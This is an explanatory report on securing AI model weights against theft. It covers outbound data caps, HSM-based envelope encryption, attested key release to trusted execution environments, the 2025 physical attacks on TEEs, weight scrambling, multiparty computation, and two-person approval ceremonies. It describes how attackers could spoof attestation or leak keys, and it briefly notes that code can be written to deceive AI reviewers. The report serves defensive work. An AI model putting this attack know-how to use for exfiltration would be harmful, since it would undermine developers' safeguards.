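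A cap also protects small models less well. A distilled model with 20 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 20 gigabytes and could leave the same enclave in less than 12 days, even without further compression.

### The cost for distributed training

A Weight Enclave must fit in one building, and the draft prohibits direct network connections between enclaves. Transfers above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. These rules would interfere with training across several data centres, which developers may want when one site can't supply enough power or accelerators.

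In the simplest form of distributed training, each site calculates changes to the weights from different text, and all sites combine their changes after every step. The changes are about as large as the model. A step normally takes seconds, but for a trillion weights at 8 bits each, a site would have to send about 1 terabyte per step, which would take 93 days under a cap of 1 megabit a second.

Some training methods communicate far less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes one, DiLoCo, in which sites train separately and combine their results only occasionally, for example every 100 steps. If a step takes ten seconds, the sites exchange results about every 17 minutes. Sending 1 terabyte in that time still requires 8 gigabits a second, 8,000 times the cap.

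Couriers could carry enough data, but the delay would be a problem. A 1-terabyte drive on a 12-hour journey carries as much data as a 185-megabit-per-second connection would in that time, and a case of 100 such drives matches 18.5 gigabits per second. The draft mentions daily exchanges by physical media as a speculative possibility for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. If each training step took ten seconds, the sites would go 8,640 steps between exchanges instead of 100, and their versions of the model could become too different to combine well.

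The SL5 Task Force does not know whether any long-distance network connection can be secure against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and lists this as a major open question. If none can, the rule on physical media would severely restrict or prevent distributed training. A developer would then have to build much larger single sites or accept slower progress.

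### Anthropic's outbound controls

Anthropic already uses a weaker form of this defence. In May 2025 it introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. These controls were part of its ASL-3 protections, a set of security and misuse safeguards under its own safety policy. In its report on these protections, Anthropic described most of the new security measures as established practice but called this one more unusual and experimental.

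The controls had an immediate benefit, even without a low cap. To set limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which also improved their ability to detect intrusions. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. When it announced the measures, Anthropic said it expected to reach limits "over time" that would make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even after a serious break-in, but it did not say it had reached them.

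The controls were still in place in 2026. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview lists them first among its notable security measures, but describes them only as making large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a later report, outbound limits were among ten listed controls, and Anthropic had removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't judge how low the limits are or how many exceptions they have.

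According to the same summary, Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack, and believes no frontier developer can. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considers this inadequate now that the company has Model 2, the stronger model it has kept internal. A cap may still delay a state, but the developer has to assume that such an attacker will try to disable the cap, use another route or wait.

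Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to move its weights to networks with no outside connection, and that the outbound controls were a step towards this. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It is more optimistic in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October. Anthropic reports that it has built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though without physical security to match, and that it plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

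The roadmap also describes a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built it to protect the integrity of its models' output, but the same kind of check could also make it harder to hide stolen data in answers. A separate machine that repeats the calculation can flag words the model would have been unlikely to choose. Brown and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Rinberg and others to combine such verification with upload limits. If verification reduced the share of text that could carry hidden data from a tenth to a thousandth, the theft that takes 188 days in their text-only case would take about 51 years.

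## What can a hardware security module protect if the weights do not fit inside it?

An HSM is far too small and slow to run a frontier model, but it can hold the 32-byte key that decrypts the model's weights. The developer can therefore use an HSM to control which machines can read the weights, but not what those machines do with them afterward.

### From master key to encrypted shards

The usual method is envelope encryption, which means encrypting the large file with one key and then encrypting that key with another. For a model's weights, it works as follows:

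1. The HSM generates a master key *K*, which never leaves it in readable form.
2. For each version of the model, the HSM generates a file key *F*. It gives the machine preparing the model both *F* and an encrypted copy, *E* = Enc(*K*, *F*).
3. The machine divides the weights into shards *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on. It encrypts each one with *F* and a different nonce *Nᵢ*, a number that it never reuses: *Cᵢ* = Enc(*F*, *Nᵢ*, *Wᵢ*).
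4. The machine stores the encrypted shards with *E* beside them, then deletes *F* and the readable weights.

To load the model, a server sends *E* to the HSM and receives *F*. The HSM handles only a few dozen bytes, whatever the size of the model. If all 5,000 copies of a large service restarted at once, the HSM would have to decrypt 5,000 file keys, which a fast one could do in seconds.

Dividing the weights into shards lets many accelerators load their parts at the same time. It also keeps each shard within the limit of AES-GCM, a common encryption method that can safely encrypt only about 69 gigabytes with one key and nonce. A 1-terabyte model therefore needs at least 15 shards. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic to running models on protected hardware, warns that developers could exceed such limits more easily with weights than with ordinary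 data, especially if they encrypt many models with the same key.

Replacing the master key takes little computation because the HSM only has to re-encrypt the file keys. The developer can also make every encrypted copy of a model useless, including copies a thief has already taken, by deleting the model's file key and everything that could recover that key. This is the closest thing to revocation for weights. But it fails if the thief also has the key or a readable copy, and the developer loses the model too unless it keeps a copy that doesn't depend on the deleted key.

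An HSM can protect the weights from tampering as well as theft. RAND recommends checking weights with hashes and digital signatures. The HSM can sign a list of the shards' hashes, and each server can verify the list before loading anything. An intruder who altered a shard in storage would then have to obtain a new signature.

Encryption of this kind is a basic precaution. At its first security level, RAND asks for at least 128-bit encryption, and at its second, 256-bit encryption with all keys in a key management system. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, in a misconfigured storage account, on a courier's drive and on the network between data centres. A thief may still keep the encrypted files for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

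### Releasing the key to an approved machine

An intruder who takes over an inference server can use that server's permissions to request the key that decrypts the weight file. Developers can reduce this risk by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's own operating system and operators. The processor encrypts the region's memory, disables debugging tools and can sign a statement identifying the software running there.

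Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, worked with Anthropic on a reference design. When an inference server starts, it obtains the weights in six steps:

1. A loader program on the server starts the TEE. The hardware calculates hashes of the software inside it, including the operating system and the start-up process.
2. The software in the TEE generates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the hashes and the temporary public key.
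3. The TEE opens an encrypted connection to a key server, which controls access to the master key, and sends it the attestation document and the encrypted file key *E*.
4. The key server verifies the hardware's signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.
5. If everything matches, the key server has *E* decrypted and encrypts the file key *F* with the temporary public key. It sends the result back.
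6. The TEE recovers *F*, decrypts the shards in protected memory and loads the model.

The temporary public key has to be inside the signed document. Otherwise, an intruder on the server could forward a genuine attestation with its own public key and receive a file key that only it could decrypt. Attestation documents are not secret, but an intruder who replays an old one cannot decrypt the file key without the matching private key.

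This procedure depends on a chain of trust much like the one for websites. The key server has the chip manufacturer's root public key and traces the attestation signature back to it. A developer that no longer trusts its cloud provider's administrators must still trust the manufacturer. Anyone who steals a chip's attestation key can also sign false statements about the software the chip is running.

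The protection has to extend to the accelerators, which are separate from the main processor. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE features and can receive encrypted weights. The main processor's TEE can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, or the accelerator can obtain the key directly, so that the main processor only forwards data it cannot read. If an accelerator lacks these features, the developer can restrict access to the connection, but the weights still travel over it unencrypted.

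The software inside the TEE also has to be trustworthy, because attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. A flaw in how the program reads users' requests could let an attacker run code beside the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small program that only loads models and answers requests. Everyone who relies on it should be able to inspect its source code, and a reproducible build lets them check that the program was made from that code. Because the program contains no secrets, the same team can reuse it for many models.

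Gekker and colleagues report that experts ranked this approach, known as confidential computing, fourth among priorities in AI security. Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. However, Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, and manufacturers have no common standard for attestation.

### Who can change the rules for the key

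An attacker may find it easier to change the key server's access policy than to defeat the TEE. Suppose a developer stores its encrypted weights and its keys with the same cloud company. Even if the HSM works correctly, an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy, then use an ordinary computer to request the file key and decrypt the weights.

The developer could run the key server on its own hardware, outside the cloud company's control, but it would have to build and secure a complicated system, including the code that checks attestations. It could instead put the key server inside the TEE, so the encryption key never leaves protected memory. RAND's fourth and fifth security levels effectively require this arrangement. However, some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key kept only in their memory is lost when they shut down.

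When a developer finds a flaw in its TEE software, it must install a new version and remove the old one from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker could start the old version, pass attestation, receive the key and use the flaw to extract the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline for particularly risky models and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. This treats the decryption key like an offline root key, and how practical it is depends on how often servers restart. If each copy of a model restarts once a month, a service with 5,000 copies needs the key about seven times an hour, so the key server has to be online almost continuously. An internal system with ten copies needs it about once every three days, which is rare enough for staff to approve each release.

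### Readable weights in accelerator memory

Even when the key is released correctly, the weights end up readable inside the machine. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that confidential computing on current Nvidia accelerators controls access to the main memory but does not encrypt its contents. The paper argues that decrypting the weights every time the accelerator reads them would be too slow. Someone who can probe the memory directly might therefore copy the weights without the key.

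*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a way to decrypt weights on every read in edge devices, such as phones and car computers. The main processor and the AI accelerator in these devices usually share memory. Naskar loaded three small models onto an Nvidia Jetson computer and recovered every weight from this shared memory using ordinary administrator privileges.

In Naskar's design, the shared memory contains only encrypted weights. Each device has a private key built into its chip. The developer encrypts a model with its own AES key, then encrypts that key for the device, together with a hash identifying the approved application. A secure part of the chip decrypts the model key, checks the application and passes the key to a decryption engine between the memory and the accelerator.

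The engine decrypts the weights in blocks of 64 bytes. For a block at address *a*, it calculates

*m* = *c* ⊕ AES(*k*, *N* ‖ *a*/64)

Here *c* is the encrypted block, *k* is the model key and *N* is a number unique to the model. ‖ joins two numbers end to end, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits so that equal bits give 0 and different bits give 1. AES works on 16 bytes at a time, so the formula is shorthand for several calculations per block. Including the address gives each block a different mask. If two blocks shared a mask, combining their encrypted forms with ⊕ would cancel the mask and leave *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂. If one of the blocks was all zeros, which is common in models with many zero weights, this would reveal the other block.

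The engine can calculate the mask while it waits for the memory to respond. On three test machines, Naskar measured 4 to 17 nanoseconds for the mask and 39 to 72 nanoseconds for the memory. From these figures, he projects that the design would reach 98.4% of the available memory speed, or 22.1 gigabytes a second. Nobody has built the chip, and the projection leaves out some delays in real memory systems.

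TESSERA is some evidence that decrypting on every read need not be slow, but only on an edge device. A data-centre accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory can read about 8 terabytes a second, roughly 360 times as much as in Naskar's projection. It would need that many decryption engines, with the space and power to run them. The design is also not meant to stop attacks that open the chip, disturb its operation or measure its emissions. Since every device uses the same key for a given model, a thief who extracted the key from one device could decrypt the model's weights on all of them.

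### A small secret again

A side channel is an unintended physical leak of information, such as through a machine's power consumption, radio emissions or sound. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to steal a full set of weights this way, because side channels are too slow. But a side channel can leak the key that decrypts the weights. In one experiment that RAND cites, researchers used $3,000 of equipment outside a room to extract decryption keys from a computer inside it.

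Encrypting the weights therefore leaves a key to protect, which is the problem HSMs were designed to solve. A thief who can copy the encrypted file over a fast channel needs only a slow one to get the key, since even a leak of one bit a second would reveal it within minutes.

This also weakens a cap on outbound data. Since encrypted weights are supposed to be useless without the key, a developer may store them in ordinary cloud storage, where no strict cap applies. If the key then leaks from an inference server, a thief does not have to move the weights through the capped connection. The developer can avoid this by keeping the encrypted copies behind the cap too, and by using a different file key at each site so that one leaked key does not decrypt every copy.

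The HSM may be better protected against side channels than the machines that receive the file key from it. RAND notes that accelerators are relatively new and more likely to leak, and that researchers have shown information leaking between parts of multi-GPU systems. For its fifth security level, RAND recommends adding noise and time delays to obscure side-channel signals. Deleting the file key as soon as the weights are loaded also gives an attacker less time to recover it, although the loaded weights remain readable.

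### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs within weeks of each other. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), chipmakers promise that TEEs will protect data even if an attacker completely controls the server's operating system. The attacks bypassed the operating system by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory.

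| Attack | Type of memory | Equipment cost | Protections defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel's SGX, including its attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Intel's SGX and TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM interfered with the memory traffic, while WireTap and TEE.fail observed it. All three required physical access to a server and control of its software. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that hobbyists could observe the traffic with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. Earlier research had put the cost of doing so at about $170,000.

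The attacks exploited a compromise that the manufacturers made to protect more memory. Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer cannot read the data directly but can tell when a value repeats, which can be enough to work out a key. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers avoided this weakness but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while the server version supports up to 1 terabyte.

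Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false attestations for software outside any TEE. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting an attestation from a different computer, then ran AI workloads without protection. They did not extract weights from an Nvidia accelerator. The more serious danger for a developer is that a key server might accept a false attestation and send the file key to the attacker.

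The attacker might not even need access to the developer's building. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can buy one, extract its attestation key at leisure and use it to impersonate an approved server. The attacker would still have to obtain the encrypted weights and reach the key server, perhaps through a stolen account. The developer can prevent the use of a purchased processor by having the key server accept only those installed in its own data centres. The attacker then has to tamper with one of those, which is much harder for an outsider but possible for a technician or someone in the supply chain.

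Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope for their TEEs. SC Media reports that neither company intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) notes that the attack also worked on AMD processors with Ciphertext Hiding. This newer protection hides encrypted memory from software but not from someone measuring the wires.

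The manufacturers' position is reasonable if a TEE's main purpose is to protect customers from hackers and from each other in a well-guarded data centre. But protecting weights at RAND's fourth security level requires a TEE that resists physical attack. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not meet this requirement, and the attacks of 2025 showed that widely used server processors did not either.

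### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to make readable weights harder to use if someone copies the accelerator's memory. Serving software normally stores a model's weights in long, continuous stretches of memory and in a predictable order, so it is fairly easy to reconstruct the model from a raw copy. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in 2-megabyte pages. The accelerator keeps a map of where everything is, so its calculations do not change. CloakLM also fills the connection between the main processor and the accelerator with dummy traffic, which slows anyone copying data through it.

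The researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8, 14 and 30 billion weights:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Response time once the model is running | No measurable increase |
| Extra loading time | 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-weight model, 35.5 seconds for the 30-billion-weight model |
| Shuffling the memory | About 1.5 seconds per GPU |
| Time for an attacker to copy 48 gigabytes | Over 8 minutes, up from 45 seconds |

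At the same rate, a trillion-weight model would take about 19 minutes longer to load, although loading its parts in parallel might shorten the delay. The delay matters little if the model then runs for weeks. By comparison, Jain and colleagues cite measurements showing that TEEs increase response times by about 10% to 20%.

Without CloakLM, the researchers reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time, because the 32 memory pages holding that data can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. In another test, they simulated an attacker recording the data sent to the accelerator. The accuracy of a reconstructed image classifier with two possible answers fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

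These results are good evidence that CloakLM defeats the attacks the researchers tried, but weaker evidence that it would stop a thief who adapts. Each page still contains readable weights, and pages from the same layer may have similar statistical patterns. A thief could use these patterns to fit the pages together without trying every order, and could work on the problem for months after the theft. CloakLM also depends on the server's operating system and drivers being trustworthy, because an intruder who controls them can read the map.

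### Signing with a key that nobody puts back together

Splitting a secret among several machines could avoid having a readable copy anywhere. Threshold signing already does this for signing keys. Several devices each hold part of a key and produce a signature together without ever reassembling it. Under ICANN's M-of-N rule, by contrast, three crypto officers activate an HSM that holds the whole root key.

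RSA makes the idea easy to see. An RSA signature on a hash *h* is *s* = *h*ᵈ modulo *n*, where *d* is the private key. If one device holds *d*₁ and another holds *d*₂, with *d*₁ + *d*₂ = *d*, they can each calculate part of the signature:

*h*^*d*₁ × *h*^*d*₂ = *h*^(*d*₁ + *d*₂) = *h*ᵈ

If *n* = 33, *d* = 7 and *h* = 4, *d* can be split into shares of 3 and 4. The first device calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. The second calculates 4⁴ = 256, which leaves 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 gives 775, which leaves 16, the same signature the whole key would produce. Real systems use much larger numbers and can allow any M of N devices to sign. The devices exchange only small messages, so the overhead matters little for a key that signs a few times a quarter.

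Part of a language model's calculation can be divided in a similar way. Suppose two servers hold random-looking matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ that add up to a layer's weights *W*. For an input *x*, they can separately calculate *W*₁*x* and *W*₂*x*, and

*W*₁*x* + *W*₂*x* = *Wx*

But a model also applies functions that the servers can't compute by applying them to each share and adding the results. One common function replaces negative numbers with zero. If the true value is 3 and the servers hold shares of 5 and −2, applying the function to each share gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5 instead of 3.

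The servers could reveal *Wx* to each other and apply the function to the result, but this would gradually give away the weights. Each known pair of *x* and *Wx* provides a set of equations for *W*. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 sufficiently different examples are enough to solve for every weight, and a model processes that many tokens in a few long documents.

### Computing on split or encrypted weights

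Secure multiparty computation lets the servers calculate such functions without revealing the values, by exchanging masked data many times for each layer. PUMA, a three-server system published in 2023, took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. An ordinary accelerator can produce 50 tokens a second with a model of that size, which is about 15,000 times faster.

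Later systems using GPUs cut the time for similar models to under a minute per token, often by doing much of the work in advance. This is still hundreds or thousands of times slower than normal inference. These systems also need more storage because they usually represent each number with 64 bits. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights normally takes up 1 terabyte, but each server's share of it would take up 8 terabytes.

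Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. THOR, published in 2024, took about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with only 110 million weights. A GPU normally does this in a few milliseconds, so the encrypted calculation was roughly 100,000 times slower. THOR encrypted the user's text but left the weights readable to the server. Encrypting the weights as well would require more computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concluded in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for inference at the necessary scale and speed.

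Even fast homomorphic encryption would leave a small secret to protect, because the key that decrypts the model's answers would also decrypt its weights. An HSM could hold this key and decrypt only answers, but an intruder might send it encrypted weights disguised as answers. The HSM would need to verify where each encrypted value came from or strictly limit how much it decrypts.

### Which attackers each measure can stop

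The ratings below use RAND's attacker tiers to show roughly how capable an attacker each measure can help stop. They assume that the developer also has the other protections RAND recommends at the same level.

| Measure | Tiers it helps against | How a stronger attacker could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage and transport | OC1 and OC2 | Take over a machine or account that can request the key |
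| Attested key release to current TEEs | OC3 attackers without physical access | Exploit the TEE's software, change the key rules or tamper with the hardware |
| TEEs that resist physical attack | OC4, as one layer among several | Find an unknown flaw, leak the key through a side channel or sabotage the supply chain |
| CloakLM | Some OC3 attackers who can copy accelerator memory | Compromise the server or work out the order of the pages |
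| TESSERA, if someone builds it | OC3 attackers with physical access to an edge device | Open the chip or measure its emissions |
| Multiparty computation | Possibly OC4, if separate organisations run the servers | Compromise enough of the servers; currently too slow for frontier models |

An OC3 insider with physical access, such as a data-centre technician, is the hardest case. The equipment for the 2025 attacks is well within that tier's budget, so the developer must rely on guards, searches and supervision to protect a current TEE. HSMs are harder to open, but RAND says skilled state attackers can penetrate them too, by methods such as drilling, freezing and probing the circuits. RAND therefore calls for four independent layers of security against OC4 and eight against OC5, each able to protect the weights if all the others fail.

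## Do witnessed ceremonies and split control work for weights?

ICANN protects the DNS root key not only with hardware but also with scripts, several approvers, divided roles, witnesses, numbered seals and public records. These procedures work for a secret of any size, so an AI developer could apply them to terabytes of weights, but they suit only rare events.

### Events rare enough for a ceremony

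Nobody can usefully witness inference. Other events in a model's life happen only occasionally, and each human procedure suits some of them:

| Procedure | Suitable events | Where it stops being practical |
|---|---|---|
| Written script | Moving weights to a new site, restoring a backup, destroying old copies | Research, because nobody knows the steps in advance |
| Several approvers | Making a full copy, changing the code that handles the weights, changing the rules for releasing keys | Hundreds of access requests a week |
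| Divided roles | The same events, and much routine work if software enforces the division | Small teams without enough trained people |
| Witnesses | Transfers, destruction of drives, signing of new software | Anything that runs day and night |
| Tamper-evident custody | Drives in transit, backups, spare equipment | Weights in the memory of working machines |
| Public record | Dates of ceremonies, hashes of approved software | Details that would help an attacker |

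RAND first requires approval by several people at its third security level. They must include a key executive, such as the chief information security officer, and must approve each full copy of the weights, with the approval covering a fixed number of copies. At least two people must also approve any change to sensitive code. At the fourth level, no individual or pair can physically reach the machines without further approval. At the fifth level, nobody may work on the system alone.

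The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two people to approve any sensitive operation that the developer designates. If the operation involves weights, at least one of them must have custodian clearance, the highest of five staff levels. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in a "Red Zone", a hardened room where staff handle protected information. The draft describes these rules as particularly important because a private company has limited means of vetting its staff.

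### Moving a model on an encrypted drive

Suppose a developer has trained a 1-terabyte model at site A and wants to run it at site B instead. The SL5 draft forbids a direct network connection between the two Weight Enclaves, so the weights have to travel on encrypted media "with appropriate physical safeguards". The draft does not specify the safeguards. A plausible procedure would combine its approval rules and RAND's with the way IANA handles root-key equipment:

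1. A researcher files a request that names the model version, the destination and the number of copies, which is one. A custodian and the chief information security officer approve it.
2. The HSM at site B generates a key pair, and site B sends the public key *pk* to site A. Staff compare its hash by telephone, because an attacker who substituted another public key could decrypt the weights.
3. Two custodians at site A follow a script. Their software encrypts the weights with a new file key *F* and encrypts *F* with *pk*. It writes the results to a drive, along with a signed list of hashes for the encrypted shards and the readable weights.
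4. The custodians seal the drive in a numbered bag. They record the drive's serial number, the bag number, the time and their names, and send the two numbers to site B separately.
5. Two couriers carry the bag. Everyone who hands it over or receives it signs the record.
6. Two other custodians at site B compare the numbers, inspect the seal and check the hashes of the encrypted shards. The HSM decrypts *F* and releases it to an approved machine, which decrypts the weights and checks the final hash.
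7. Once the model runs at site B, staff there delete the private transfer key and shred the drive in front of a witness. Staff at site A delete the keys to their own copies, wipe the machines that held readable weights and destroy the old drives.

A matching hash shows that nobody changed the weights, but not whether anyone copied them, because copying a drive leaves the hash the same. The seal may show that someone opened the bag, although a skilled attacker might replace the seal. Encryption protects the weights even if a courier copies the drive, as long as the private key stays in site B's HSM. Keeping the weights secret therefore depends more on the people who control that HSM than on the couriers.

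Destroying the source copy is the least certain step. Witnesses can watch a shredder destroy a drive with a particular serial number, but they cannot tell whether another copy exists. During training, the weights spend months in the memory of thousands of accelerators, and the training software saves them repeatedly. A custody record covers only the copies somebody entered in it, so the developer has to start the record when training begins.

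The workload is manageable. A developer that sent four new versions a year to ten sites would make 40 transfers. If each one needed six people for a day, the total would be 240 working days, or roughly one full-time job.

Under RAND's fifth level, this drive could not leave site A. Media that leave the isolated network may hold at most 1% of the weights (10 gigabytes here), and total outgoing data may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. The only exception is for an HSM-like device built for machine learning, and RAND knew of none in 2024. An encrypted drive is the practical choice for now, but anyone who obtains both the drive and the key has the whole model.

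### Approving each researcher's access

Anthropic argued in 2023 that advanced AI systems need "two-party control", and compared it to vaults that open only when two people use two keys. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's own system, in which an employee who needs access to the weights authenticates with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person has to authorise the request when it is made, and the access expires automatically. An intruder who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

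The second approval protects less when requests are frequent. Suppose 100 researchers, the most that RAND's third level allows to run their own code on the weights, each ask for access once per working day. That makes 100 requests a day, or about 25,000 a year. Approvers would need more than eight hours a day to spend five minutes on each request, but only 17 minutes to spend ten seconds on each. Nearly all the requests will be legitimate, and someone who has approved thousands of them may stop reading the reasons.

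Even a careless second approval leaves a record and obstructs a thief who has only one stolen account. Such an approval gives little protection against a researcher who plans to steal the weights, because the theft may require the same access as the researcher's normal work. Anthropic's security standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have lasting access or can request temporary access. The standard therefore doesn't cover anyone entitled to make a request under two-party control. When Anthropic introduced the measures, it said it would keep improving its defences against such people.

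An approver also can't control who uses the access once it is granted. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but borrowed or stolen access could allow either.

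A developer can make approvals more meaningful by requiring fewer of them. Researchers could do most of their work through a restricted interface that needs no separate approval, so that the two-person rule applies only to unusual requests. The developer could also test whether approvers still read requests by occasionally sending fake ones that they should refuse.

### Signing the code that runs the model

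Signing inference code is the closest match to a root-key ceremony. This code reads the weights and controls what leaves the machine, so a small malicious change could make it send out weights instead of answers. But people change it in separate steps and can examine each change before it takes effect.

After reviewers approve a program, the signing HSM signs its hash, much as a root HSM signs a subordinate key. Each accelerator verifies the signature before running the program. Once signed, the program can produce billions of answers without anyone using the signing key again. A developer can use a signature to delegate permission to handle the weights, though not the model's abilities.

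At RAND's fourth level, the TEE that holds the weights may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to check everything they run, down to the small programs that perform individual calculations. A signing ceremony could work as follows:

1. A programmer proposes a change, and at least 24 hours pass before two reviewers approve it. RAND requires this delay at its fourth level because an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight.
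2. Two teams build the program separately from the approved source code and compare the hashes.
3. Custodians activate the signing HSM under an M-of-N rule, confirm that it has received the same hash, and sign.
4. They enter the hash in a log that nobody can edit. RAND suggests protecting such logs with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

The signature shows that people approved the program, but they may have missed a flaw. The SL5 draft also warns of composition attacks, in which a compromised host computer runs approved operations in a harmful order. For example, one operation might copy a block of memory into a buffer, and another might send that buffer out as the model's answer. Both have valid signatures and legitimate uses, but together they can leak weights. The accelerator's firmware could reject any sequence that nobody has approved, or the developer could merge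 many small operations into a few larger programs and review those. The draft lists the feasibility of such methods for training, inference and interpretability research as an open question.

Signing can become routine too. A team that updates its inference software every week needs 52 ceremonies a year, and researchers may want to run new code several times a day. The developer could reserve the full ceremony for the few programs that load the weights and control the output, and review other code more lightly. This is safe only if everything the other code produces must pass through those few programs.

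Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on changes to the code repositories that matter most for its weights, and additional reviews for some of them. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time. However, the SL5 draft warns that attackers may write code to deceive AI reviewers, so an AI review is a poor substitute for either of the two human approvals.

### Collusion

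A two-person rule fails if both people work for the attacker. Suppose 20 people can approve access, and each has an independent 1% chance of working for an attacker in a given year. The size of the group then matters as much as the number of approvals:

| Approvals needed | Chance that the attacker has enough people |
|---|---|
| Any 1 of 20 | 18% |
| Any 2 of 20 | 1.7% |
| Any 3 of 20 | 0.1% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 0.1% |

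Requiring a second approver reduces the risk by a factor of about 11. Adding a third approver reduces it again by a similar factor, and so does cutting the group from 20 people to five.

Real risks are less independent than this, because a bribed employee could recruit a friend, and the same malware could infect both approvers' computers. The 1% figure is also probably too low when the attacker is a state. The experts RAND consulted gave OC3 and OC4 attackers a 60% to 80% chance of succeeding against a given target through bribery or extortion, and OC5 attackers more than 80%. These estimates are for a whole organisation rather than each employee, but an attacker who has recruited one employee can keep looking for another.

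NIST's guidance, which the SL5 draft reproduces, suggests rotating approval duty to make collusion harder. Rotation helps if only the people on duty can approve, because an attacker cannot be sure whom to recruit. If everyone on the rota can approve at any time, a longer rota gives the attacker more people to choose from.

### Emergencies and delay

An attacker may not have to corrupt two people if an emergency route bypasses them. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems may give certain people "break glass" access, sometimes to every relevant encryption key. These people may work in legal or operations departments, and some are easier to deceive than security staff. Ordinary software can have similar weaknesses, such as a command that forces a change through without review. In 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them.

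RAND's fifth security level allows no emergency access to keys, so if staff lose a key, the data it protects are lost forever. ICANN, by contrast, gave seven people key shares for recovering the backups of its root key. A developer can accept losing a key at one site if another site has a working copy, but losing the keys at every site would mean losing the model.

NIST also cautions that dual authorisation can be dangerous when public safety depends on an immediate response. A developer could avoid much of this problem by letting any one authorised person shut down a system or cancel access, while requiring two people to start the system or grant access.

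The 24-hour review creates a harder conflict when the software needs an urgent repair, because attackers may already be exploiting the flaw. The developer could return to an older signed version that does not have the flaw, or switch off the service until the review ends. RAND's fifth level forbids staff to break security rules even when the system is down.

### Outside witnesses and auditors

ICANN's crypto officers do not work for ICANN, but an AI company's custodians, approvers and security chief normally all work for the company. Two employees might both obey an executive who ordered an unrecorded copy. RAND's fourth level addresses part of this problem by including instructions for staff on how to report suspicious access externally, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved. Under the SL5 draft, a developer's own security chief or site manager certifies its facilities.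 The draft leaves open whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

Security rules make it difficult to bring in outside witnesses. RAND's fourth level bars third parties from the weights and the protected machines. The SL5 draft would admit an outsider to a Red Zone only if a custodian escorted them at all times. It also bans cameras and microphones there, so a developer apparently could not film a ceremony as IANA does. But a witness does not have to go near the weights. Staff could bring a sealed drive to another room, where the witness could check its number and watch its destruction. The witness could also compare the hash of newly signed code with the hash the accelerators report through attestation.

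A developer can publish only part of what it records. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is redacted, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's current protections. All of Anthropic's full-time employees can read the complete version. A developer could still publish the dates of ceremonies, the number of copies made and destroyed, and the hashes of approved programs, which would reveal little about its defences.

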